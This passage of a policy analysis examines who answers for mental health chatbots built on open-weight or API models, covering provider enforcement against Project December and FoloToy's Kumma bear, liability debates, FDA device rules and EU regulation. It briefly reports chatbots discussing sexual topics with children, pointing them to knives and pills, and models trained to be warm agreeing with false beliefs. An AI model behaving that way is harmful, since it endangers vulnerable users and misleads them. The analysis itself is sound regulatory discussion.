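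An API provider receives a running app's system prompt with every message, so it could easily search for apps that tell a model to pose as a psychologist. It could also count how often an app's users mention suicide, and ask the app maker what happens when they do. An open-weight developer can do neither. Anthropic says that its Safeguards team monitors for violations and that it may warn customers, slow their access, or suspend or terminate their accounts.

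Monitoring has limits, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its help page for app makers, *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, describes the company's safety features as "not failsafe" and its customers as a second line of defense. A small firm is mistaken if it chooses an API because it expects the provider to take care of safety.

Some protections in a provider's own chatbot won't reach apps built on the same model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes training ChatGPT to steer suicidal users toward help, blocking unsafe replies with classifiers, and suggesting breaks during long sessions. The trained behavior probably carries over to these apps, at least partly, because it is in the model's weights. The break reminders are a feature of ChatGPT, so an app maker would have to build its own.

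### Project December

In 2020 Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to build Project December, a website where people could talk to chatbots or design their own. He started with a borrowed beta-testing credential, which suggests that account checks were weak at the time. One visitor made a bot that imitated his dead fiancée. The San Francisco Chronicle told his story in *The Jessica Simulation* in July 2021, and the site suddenly became popular.

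Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that within days of an earlier article, OpenAI raised concerns that people might train bots to be racist or overtly sexual, and set conditions that included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, partly because he thought a conversation with a bot was "the most private conversation you can have". At the beginning of September, about six weeks after that earlier article, OpenAI notified him that it was ending his access.

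The site's best-known bot, Samantha, ran on weaker models for a while before Rohrer shut it down. One of those models may have been GPT-2, since *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* describes the site as built on both GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights in 2019 and could not take them back. NDTV (2021) reported that Rohrer then urged other developers not to build on GPT-3, warning that OpenAI would destroy their "life's work". The risk he described is a good business reason to self-host.

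### FoloToy

OpenAI moved much faster in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that originally ran on GPT-4o. It discussed sexual topics in detail and told the testers where to find dangerous objects in the home (Malay Mail, 2025). The group published its findings on November 13, and by the next day OpenAI had told the group that it had suspended FoloToy (CNN, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*, 2025).

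OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules apply to every developer who uses its API, and that it monitors and enforces them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). It did not indicate that it had noticed the AI teddy bear before the watchdog group did.

FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, spent what it called a "full week of rigorous review" on them, and put them back on sale before the end of the month. It is unclear which model the toys used when they returned. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* (Landymore) cites a FoloToy web page that let customers choose between models, including OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. Neither company would confirm that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. The news agency AFP found that FoloToy's website described a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company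 ByteDance. The two accounts could both be right if customers had a choice of models.

That choice of models also limited what OpenAI could achieve. In some of the tests, the advice on finding knives, pills and matches came from a model made by the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's suspension did not affect that model.

The episode apparently ended with a safer toy. When the campaigners tested Kumma again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). The suspension may have helped, but so may FoloToy's lost sales and the widespread press coverage.

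About a week after the suspension, Landymore reported in *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears, Even After They Were Pulled* that Amazon was still selling other teddy bears that used OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have checked them and found nothing wrong. Still, press coverage seems to be the surest way to get a provider's attention.

Neither Project December nor Kumma was a mental health app. Testers could show in an afternoon that Kumma, a teddy bear, talked about sex, but an app that slowly makes someone more dependent or more deluded is much harder to catch. Two founders who found such problems in their own companion bot, built with Anthropic's API, shut it down themselves. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes users who were close to homelessness or had thoughts of self-harm, and a few who chatted incessantly.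 The founders knew this because they were close to their users, whereas a provider with thousands of customers would have had to look for these problems.

### A safer version or a fixed one

When a provider releases a safer model, some customers may stay on the old one, because providers often keep old models available so that customers' products don't break. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and described it as safer, but Kumma was still using GPT-4o by default that November. A provider can force customers to switch by retiring the old model.

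A forced model change is a problem for an app maker that has tested its product carefully. A clinical trial like Therabot's tests one set of weights with one system prompt and one set of filters. If the provider replaces the model, the app maker no longer knows whether the results apply, and it has to repeat its safety tests on the provider's schedule. Using a dated version of the model helps until the provider retires that version. The provider might also adjust its own filters, which could change the replies even if the model stays the same.

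An app maker that runs its own copy of a model decides when that model changes. If it changes only the prompt and the app starts missing crises, it knows that a change in the model was not the cause. Outside researchers could check its results years later on the same weights if the app maker shared those weights.

Sudden changes can also hurt users directly. In 2023 the companion app Replika changed how its characters behaved, and some users were distraught. Andrew McCarroll, who had started using the app during a period of mental and physical illness, complained that the company had "basically lobotomized" his companion, according to the Reuters story *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* in Lincoln Daily News. Self-hosting doesn't protect users from this kind of change, because Replika's own maker decided on it, and self-hosting only protects an app maker from its supplier.

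Privacy is the other main attraction of open-weight models, since no API provider reads or stores the conversations. That matters a good deal in a clinical study like Therabot's. The benefit is smaller at Fernlight, where a four-person team with no security specialist would be guarding the conversations. An API provider also needs some access to conversations to spot a dangerous app, so this privacy removes a possible source of help for users.

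The worst outcome is staying on a model version that nobody has tested. An app maker that downloaded Llama 2 in 2023 could still be running it today, despite its poor results in Moore and colleagues' tests. A team that validates its model and reviews it regularly benefits from keeping the same version, but Fernlight would mostly be preserving the model's faults.

### The case for relying on reputation

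One argument for treating API providers more leniently is that they have a reputation to protect. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) make a general version of this argument about consumer products in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They argue that the threat of lawsuits adds little to the safety of many widely sold goods, because customers already punish companies that sell dangerous ones.

The argument starts with an informed buyer. If people know that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in injuries, they will pay for it, and the manufacturer will fit it without the threat of a lawsuit. Real buyers know less, but they react to news. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla lost 90 percent of its juice sales after an E. coli outbreak. Concern for reputation should influence large firms most, since the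 press covers them closely and a scandal over one product can damage sales of the others.

Regulation also makes many products safer, so the safety benefit of lawsuits is only what they add beyond regulation. Polinsky and Shavell found no measurable effect of product liability on safety in studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine. Lawsuits also compensate victims, but many victims already have insurance, and each dollar they receive costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability often costs more than it is worth for widely sold goods.

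Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this argument holds lawsuits to a far stricter standard of proof than markets. The few studies of how lawsuits affect safety rely on rough measures, while the evidence for market discipline is mostly anecdotal. They cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said product liability influenced design more than either regulation or reputation did.

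Defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall, so customers learned of the danger after much of the harm had happened. Customers often learn of dangers because someone sued, so without lawsuits, reputation would put less pressure on manufacturers. Switching brands also does nothing for the person already injured, and only a lawsuit makes the manufacturer answer to that person.

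In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply to their critics that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They add that the critics ignore the costs of product liability and cite no study in which it reduced accidents. They compare the system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn. They accept that lawsuits can publicize dangers, but doubt that this matters much for popular products, whose faults tend to become known anyway.

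### When reputation fails

For mental health apps, I think Goldberg and Zipursky have the stronger argument, largely because of what Polinsky and Shavell concede. Polinsky and Shavell accept that sales may barely fall when harm is infrequent, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product, and harm from these apps can be all of these. People usually come to the apps already distressed, so even their families may not be able to tell whether the app made things worse. The conversations are private, and many users tell nobody about them. In the Chai case, the public learned what the chatbot had written because a widow gave the logs to a newspaper. Lawsuits against OpenAI have made other private conversations public.

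Users also can't avoid a model if they don't know its name. Anthropic requires apps to disclose that users are talking to an AI, but not that the AI is Claude. This matters for the economic argument because Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for liability when a company injures people who are not its customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill. Subscribers to an API-based app are somewhere between customers and strangers. Some of their money reaches the provider, but they bought nothing from it and may never have heard of it. Users would learn more from Meta's rule that apps display "Built with Llama," if app makers followed it.

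The market can also reward providers for features that may harm users. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Reuters that the company emphasized sexual roleplay once it realized this could increase subscriptions. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, denied ever having promised adult content. OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. Landymore notes that users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and that the company's next models were more "conversational", with a choice of personalities. A warmer style isn't necessarily dangerous, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them more likely to accept false beliefs. Customers who immediately notice a cold style may never notice that a model has agreed with something untrue.

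Reputational pressure works when a harm is vivid and the press knows whose model is involved. Headlines about FoloToy's bear mentioned OpenAI, and OpenAI acted within a day. Open-weight developers face less of this pressure because they can point out that someone else altered the model. After the death in Belgium, Chai's co-founder publicly said that EleutherAI's model was not to blame.

So API use is an imperfect guide to whether a company has a reputation to protect. Meta and Alibaba release open weights and have enormous businesses to protect, so they have reason to train those models carefully before release, even if they can do little afterward. Fernlight's API twin has a famous supplier but no reputation of its own. If a scandal ruined it, the four founders could open an account with another provider and relaunch the app under a new name.

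## When does the FDA treat a mental health chatbot as a medical device, and who answers for it?

The FDA treats a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness. The app maker must then show that the whole product is safe and effective, even if another company trained the model inside it. Most mental health apps avoid these requirements because their makers sell them as wellness products, which the FDA largely leaves alone. The FDA would classify Fernlight and its API twin the same way, because the test depends on what an app is for, not where its model runs.

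### The definition of a device

Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition also covers products that their makers intend to affect "any function of the body". Read literally, that could include an app that teaches slow breathing.

In December 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. Under section 520(o)(1)(B), software is not a device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition. The exclusion does not depend on how safe the software is, so a meditation app does not become a device just because it harms someone.

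Most cases therefore depend on intended use. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers, defines this as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The FDA can infer their intent from what they say, how they designed the product, or how they distribute it. Fernlight's terms of service say the app is not therapy, but the FDA could still infer a medical purpose if the founders had trained the model on therapy sessions for depression or advertised the app in a support group for depressed people.

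Users' reasons for using the app matter much less. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools, and argues that this complicates the idea of intended use. Some of Fernlight's subscribers talk to it about depression, but that alone probably doesn't make it a medical device. The founders would have a weaker case that it isn't one if they noticed those subscribers and began adapting the app to them.

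### Stress and anxiety disorders

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document dated January 6, covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to users and other people. FDA staff do not intend to examine whether such a product is a device or, if it is one, whether it follows the rules for devices. The guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else. The agency also warns that falling under this policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

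Claims about stress management, relaxation, sleep and self-esteem count as general wellness if they do not mention a disease. An app maker can therefore say its product helps people manage stress, but not that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder". The FDA does allow makers to mention some chronic conditions if experts generally accept that healthy habits help with them. One of its examples is software that records a person's sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety".

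The low-risk condition is harder to apply to a chatbot. A product fails it if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology that could endanger people unless specific regulatory controls are applied. The FDA's examples are physical, such as lasers, sunlamps and electrical brain stimulators. A chatbot that misses a suicidal message can also endanger someone, but the guidance's discussion of risk doesn't mention conversation.

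Speakers at the FDA advisory committee's November 2025 meeting disagreed about this, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, asked the committee to affirm that wellness products like Ash can remain low risk under the current guidance. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the health research group NCHR, said that wellness tools and mental health devices overlap and that vulnerable users may quickly move from mild problems to a crisis. The guidance's examples are consistent with Hull's position, but Zuckerman's description is much closer to how people use these apps.

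The FDA also recommends that makers consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type. It regulates computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, so an app that leads users through a course of cognitive behavioral therapy may look like a regulated product even if its maker mentions only stress.

Even if the FDA decided that chatbots are not low risk, it would not automatically have authority over all of them. The low-risk condition comes from the guidance, and Congress did not include it in the 2016 exclusion. The FDA would still have to show that an app was connected to a disease or condition.

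Finally, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some products that probably are devices, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Its examples include software that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when they feel more anxious, and software that provides education, reminders or motivation to people recovering from addiction. The agency could start enforcing its rules against these products without asking Congress.

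### Fernlight with one sentence changed

Fernlight's listing offers "stress support" and mentions no illness. Stress management is a wellness purpose, and the app uses nothing like a laser or an implant, so the FDA would probably leave it alone. If the founders intend it only for ordinary stress, it may not be a device at all.

The FDA says that a product loses its wellness status if its user interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases or guidance on treatment, but this passage probably applies only to sensors. It follows a discussion of sensors that estimate things like blood pressure, and a broader reading would conflict with the FDA's own example about living well with anxiety. If the passage did cover chatbots, Fernlight would lose its wellness status the first time its model told a subscriber that they might have depression.

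Suppose the founders add "Fernlight helps treat anxiety disorders" to the listing. The app is now a medical device, even though the model, the prompt and the keyword list haven't changed, and it is illegal to sell without the FDA's authorization. The table shows how the FDA would probably treat this wording and some milder ones.

| Sentence in the listing | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you manage stress" | The FDA leaves it alone | Stress management is a general wellness purpose |
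| "Teaches relaxation skills which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety" | The FDA probably leaves it alone | The sentence mentions a condition but only promises help through healthy habits |
| "Gives people diagnosed with anxiety a coping skill each day" | Probably a device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules | This resembles the "skill of the day" example |
| "Helps treat anxiety disorders" | A device that needs authorization | The FDA uses this claim as an example of what falls outside the wellness policy |

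The third sentence would protect a simple app better than it would protect Fernlight. Offering a daily skill from a fixed list is very different from holding an open-ended conversation with someone who has an anxiety disorder, and the FDA can look at what the app actually does.

To get authorization, a company normally takes one of three routes. The quickest, 510(k), requires it to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify a new type of device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to prove independently that the device is safe and effective. Fernlight would probably need a De Novo request, because nobody legally sells a generative therapy chatbot that it could use for comparison. Zuckerman argued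 that the FDA should never accept the 510(k) route for these products and should require randomized trials.

The founders couldn't afford such a trial and would presumably delete the sentence. The app would then be a wellness product again, though people with anxiety disorders would still be using it.

### The manufacturer's duties

If an app is a device, the FDA places most duties on its manufacturer. The FDA's (2025) clearance letter to UpDoc, which makes a diabetes app, lists the usual ones. The company must register with the agency, list its device, run a quality system, label the device truthfully and report harm connected with it. It must also go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has already approved a plan for such changes. Replacing the language model in a therapy chatbot would almost certainly be a significant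 change.

The manufacturer must also answer for software it did not write. The FDA has long said in its guidance on off-the-shelf software that a company that builds such software into a device gives up some control over the software but remains responsible for the device's safety. Fernlight's founders could not excuse a missed crisis by saying that Alibaba or Meta had trained the model.

Small companies find this difficult. At the November 2025 meeting, the chief executive of one small company, CooperSoft, asked the FDA to simplify what it expects for commercial off-the-shelf software. The task is even harder with a language model, because nobody can list all of its possible outputs.

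An API customer can try to get help from its supplier. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to review their contracts for audit rights, notice of updates and help after an incident. A hospital software company might get such terms, but a four-person startup probably would not. Fernlight has no supplier to negotiate with and would have to find the model's weaknesses itself.

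### Does publishing weights create a duty?

A developer that only publishes a general-purpose model probably has no duties to the FDA. Alibaba offers Qwen3 for almost any use, so it is hard to argue that the company intends the model to treat a disease. In its 2025 briefing, the FDA said that foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other products on, "may not themselves be medical devices". In 2026 the agency wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance.

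A language model in a therapy chatbot could count as a device, because the legal definition includes "any component, part, or accessory". But the FDA's rules on registration and quality systems generally exempt companies that only make components. The duty to report harm falls on manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals, and a model developer is none of these. Innolitics says that when it consulted the FDA about a foundation model in 2024, the agency treated the model in its minutes as a component of someone else's device and suggested that the model's developer could file information voluntarily.

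The FDA does not seem to have said whether a developer has any duty if it publishes weights and has no further contact with the device's manufacturer. The exemption for components makes a duty unlikely, and the developer would have trouble fulfilling one anyway, because it could not report harm from an app it had never heard of.

The answer could be different for someone who publishes a model for medical use. Compumacy, for example, intends its version of Qwen3 to assist mental health professionals. That purpose is much closer to the definition of a device than Alibaba's is, although a separate exclusion covers some software that helps clinicians make decisions. If someone uploaded a complete therapy chatbot and claimed that it treats depression, the FDA could plausibly consider that person a manufacturer, even if the download were free.

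### What the advisory committee wanted

At a November 2025 meeting, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what it should require of a therapy chatbot. The committee considered a hypothetical device built on a large language model. A doctor would prescribe it to adults aged 22 or over who had major depression and were not in therapy, and they would use it alone at home. The committee's advice does not bind the agency.

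The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that committee members saw benefits, especially earlier access to therapy for people in rural areas. They wanted a health professional to examine each patient before prescribing the device, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause symptoms similar to those of a mental illness. They also wanted patients to have a plan in case their condition worsened, and said a developer could add a button that contacts emergency services with one tap.

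Committee members thought a waiting list might not be an ideal comparison. People with depression often improve during a trial whatever treatment they receive, so the FDA usually expects the control group to use something similar without the active treatment. The Therabot trial used a waiting list. Kuta and colleagues' comparison of a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT came closer to what the committee wanted.

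The committee also asked developers to exclude as few patients as possible, whereas the Therabot team excluded people with active suicidal thoughts. Besides scores on a depression questionnaire, members wanted to know how often a device misses a safety problem and whether patients function better in daily life. They wanted testing to begin under clinicians' supervision and proceed in steps. Therabot was closely supervised, so its developers would still need an unsupervised trial before they could say much about a chatbot that people use alone.

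The FDA then asked about three versions of the device sold without a prescription. The first would be for people already diagnosed with depression, the second would diagnose and treat people itself, and the third would do so for several conditions related to sadness. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reported that panel members seemed shocked by the agency's questions and were sometimes lost for words.

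They were willing to consider the first version only for mild depression, and only if the device could verify the diagnosis and performed as well as a supervised one. They considered the second much riskier because they thought current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent. They saw the third as the most dangerous. For children and teenagers, they wanted even stronger evidence and were very uncomfortable with any use without a prescription.

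Fernlight resembles the third version in practice. Anyone can subscribe without a diagnosis, and the model will discuss whatever they bring up. The main legal difference is that its founders do not claim to diagnose or treat anything, so none of the committee's conditions would apply to them.

Several committee members thought it could be useful for a device's label to name its foundation model. With open weights, the label could identify the exact version the company downloaded, and outside researchers could test the same file. They would still need the company's fine-tuned version to reproduce the app's behavior. If the company used a model through an API, the label would need to give a dated version, which researchers could test only until the provider retired it. Wellness apps would not have to carry such a label. The committee also discussed who should be accountable when a device causes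 harm but did not reach an answer.

### How the FDA might measure risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency did not address whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. Comments closed on October 19. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

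The FDA proposes to rate each function of a device on two scales. The first is how much the software does, from only giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. The FDA would expect more evidence for functions that rate high on both.

Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples of how it rates risk. Suggesting a mild steroid cream for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room is high risk, even though the software only gives advice. Unsupervised prescribing of antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than unsupervised drug treatment for a stroke.

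Under this approach, a therapy chatbot that suggested a short walk would score low, and one that told a suicidal user whether to seek help would score high. A company could not lower the score by adding "talk to your doctor" to the chatbot's advice. The FDA might also give a higher score to software that patients use directly, because they often cannot tell whether an answer is wrong. The agency would consider how a conversation could realistically develop, since a chatbot may begin with general information and later tell someone what to do.

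This is a sensible way to think about Fernlight, but it would not apply there. Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which generative AI products are devices in the first place. The maker's claims, or other evidence of intended use, would have to make the app a device before the agency looked closely at how a conversation develops. An honest company that says its chatbot treats depression would face the whole process, while a competitor with an equally risky chatbot could avoid it by promising stress relief.

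### Testing the finished app

The FDA wants companies to test "the final user-facing device" and "not the foundation model standing alone", which means testing the fine-tuned model together with its system prompt, guardrails and user interface. This is the right choice because a developer's own safety test results may not hold after another company retrains the model, as Ibrahim and colleagues showed with their warm models.

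Testing would have two stages, which the FDA compares to the way doctors qualify. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that these stages closely resemble checks manufacturers already carry out under other names. In the first stage, the company would run the app through many standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas these tests could cover. One is how quickly the app recognizes a developing emergency and whether it wrongly reassures the user. Another is whether emotional manipulation or a long conversation can push it beyond its purpose. Both would be useful for mental health apps, since Wysa failed to notice signs of an eating disorder that built up over a conversation.

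In the second stage, the company would test the app under realistic conditions. It could try the app on real patients' records, run it in the background without showing anyone its replies, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or conduct a clinical study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a clinical study, which is more lenient than what the advisory committee wanted for depression. The agency could still require one for a high-risk chatbot.

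The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this tradeoff because premarket studies can bankrupt a small company and test only one version of a model. Lenz cautions that the FDA has been reluctant to make such tradeoffs and that its monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. At the committee meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

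For mental health chatbots, Abrams has the better case if monitoring means waiting for complaints, because harm from these apps is hard to notice. The FDA suggests having independent clinicians regularly review a sample of conversations. That would help, but someone would have to pay the clinicians, and users would have to accept that strangers might read what they wrote.

### When the model's developer changes the model

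A device's language model can change after FDA review. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that another company makes to a foundation model. Depending on the change, a manufacturer might only have to document it or might need authorization before using the new version. The FDA could also approve a plan for expected changes in advance, but a manufacturer would struggle to describe an update that its supplier has not yet designed.

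Unannounced model changes are mostly a problem for API customers. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible solutions. In 2024 Innolitics proposed running the same tests every night so that a manufacturer would notice if its cloud provider had changed a model. These tests would catch large changes in common situations but might miss a small change in how the model responds to a rare delusion.

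A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep selling the same model it tested for the FDA, which is an advantage in device regulation. To match it, API providers would have to keep model versions available for a long time and firmly commit to doing so.

But a company that hosts its own model may also miss warnings about its faults. If Alibaba published a warning that Qwen3 handled suicidal users badly, the chatbot's manufacturer would have to find it itself. A sensible FDA rule would require such companies to check regularly for known faults and explain why they have or have not switched to a newer version.

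### Who would file for a free model?

The FDA's other idea is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer would send the agency confidential information about its model, and device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Hall Render says the file might include, for example, the model's design, the sources of its training data, known failures, results on health tests and performance for different groups of people. The developer could also describe its safety measures and promise to announce updates.

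Such a file would spare many manufacturers from sending the FDA the same information and give the agency details that a developer would never show its customers. It would not authorize the model for any use. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. An API provider has some incentive because the file could help it win medical companies as paying customers. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing when the maker of a therapy app downloads them, and it may worry that a file would make it look partly responsible for the app. Developers outside the United States, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, might have even less reason to cooperate with an American agency.

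Companies other than the model's developer could file in some cases. The FDA would accept files from "platform providers", which might include a cloud company that sells access to an open model. That company could describe its hosting and filters, but it would not know what was in the training data unless the developer had published that information. A large fine-tuner could file information about its own training. A group of manufacturers could pay for shared tests of a popular model, which seems the most promising option, although the paper's proposal is about developers and platforms.

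Much of the master file would be unnecessary for an open-weight model, because anyone can see the model's design and test its behavior without permission. Promises about updates and access logs make little sense when the model is stored on the manufacturer's own computer. The important gap is the training data, which few developers of open-weight models disclose. If the FDA comes to expect master files, manufacturers that use open models could find it harder to get authorization than those that use a model through an API, even when their models are just as safe.

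### What the FDA has authorized

The FDA does not appear to have authorized any generative AI chatbot for mental health care. In November 2025 Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device center, told the advisory committee that none of the AI devices the FDA had authorized used generative AI for mental health conditions, according to the FDA's minutes. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), an app vendor's page, reports that the agency's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA has authorized some digital treatments that don't hold conversations. In July 2026, for example, it cleared Motivista, prescription software for certain symptoms of schizophrenia.

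Yet the FDA has already let one company offer AI-led therapy without authorization. Under a pilot called TEMPO, a manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorization, while it offers its device to patients in a new Medicare program for chronic conditions. The Medicare program covers depression and anxiety, and the FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers for the pilot in each of four clinical areas.

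Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* describes products from two participants, Limbic and SonderMind. Limbic's Unpacked uses a voice AI agent to deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy by phone. Clinicians oversee the service, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. SonderMind is making an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication.

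Selection for the pilot does not show that a product works. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses. The manufacturers must collect and report data on patients' results. Limbic can therefore treat Medicare patients with the FDA's permission even though the agency has not authorized any AI therapist.

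The FDA has authorized no generative AI device unless one counts UpDoc, a diabetes app it cleared in December 2025. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients. But the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions neither generative AI nor a language model. The agency describes a "Conversation Service" and compares the product with an older insulin calculator.

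Both descriptions can be accurate. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA required the company to keep the dosing logic fixed in any later changes under its approved plan for changes. UpDoc therefore belongs in a count of all devices that contain a language model, but not in a count limited to devices in which generative AI makes the medical decision.

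A therapy chatbot could not easily follow UpDoc's example, because in therapy the conversation is the treatment. UpDoc's maker can separate the risky decision from the conversation, and the FDA can check that decision with ordinary software tests. A therapy company could use fixed rules to detect a crisis or choose an exercise, but its model would still have to find the right words for someone severely depressed, and the FDA has not yet decided how a company should prove that its model can do this.

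## How does EU law divide duties between the app maker and the model developer?

EU law puts most duties on the company that sells a chatbot under its own name, much as US device law does. The Medical Device Regulation determines whether Fernlight needs a certificate before it can go on sale. The AI Act adds rules for AI systems and for the models inside them, so the model developer also has some duties, mostly documentation. A developer that gives its weights away is exempt from several of them.

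### When a chatbot is a medical device

The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation determine this intended purpose. The European test depends more on the company's own words than the FDA's does, because the FDA can also infer a purpose from how a company designed or distributed its product. Software for lifestyle and well-being purposes is not a medical device, according to one of the Regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the rules.

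The EU's highest court interpreted an earlier law in a similar way in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012). BioSemi sold a system that recorded the brain's electrical activity, and a competitor argued that it needed certification. The court held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

The main guidance on software is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), revised in June 2025. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance isn't legally binding. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explanation for software companies, says that the outcome depends almost entirely on what a company claims its software does, not how it works. If so, Fernlight's "stress support" and its API-based counterpart are both wellness products.

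Some experts would judge the chatbot's behavior instead. The law firm DORDA argues in *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* that a wellness chatbot falls outside the Regulation only if its maker technically prevents it from making medical statements, which is difficult with a language model. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, argue that language models with therapy-like functions belong under medical device law. Judging behavior would protect users better, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the manufacturer's intention. If Fernlight's model generated a claim that it could treat a subscriber's depression, a regulator might attribute that claim to the founders because it came from their product, even though they didn't write it.

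### Risk classes and certificates

The Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Manufacturers of ordinary class I software can declare compliance themselves. For class IIa and above, manufacturers need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has approved to assess devices.

Rule 11 sets the class for most software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). Software that doesn't fit any of the rule's categories is in class I. The International Bar Association's *Digital therapeutics and AI-driven health apps* summarizes the rule as putting software for diagnosis or therapy in class IIa or higher.

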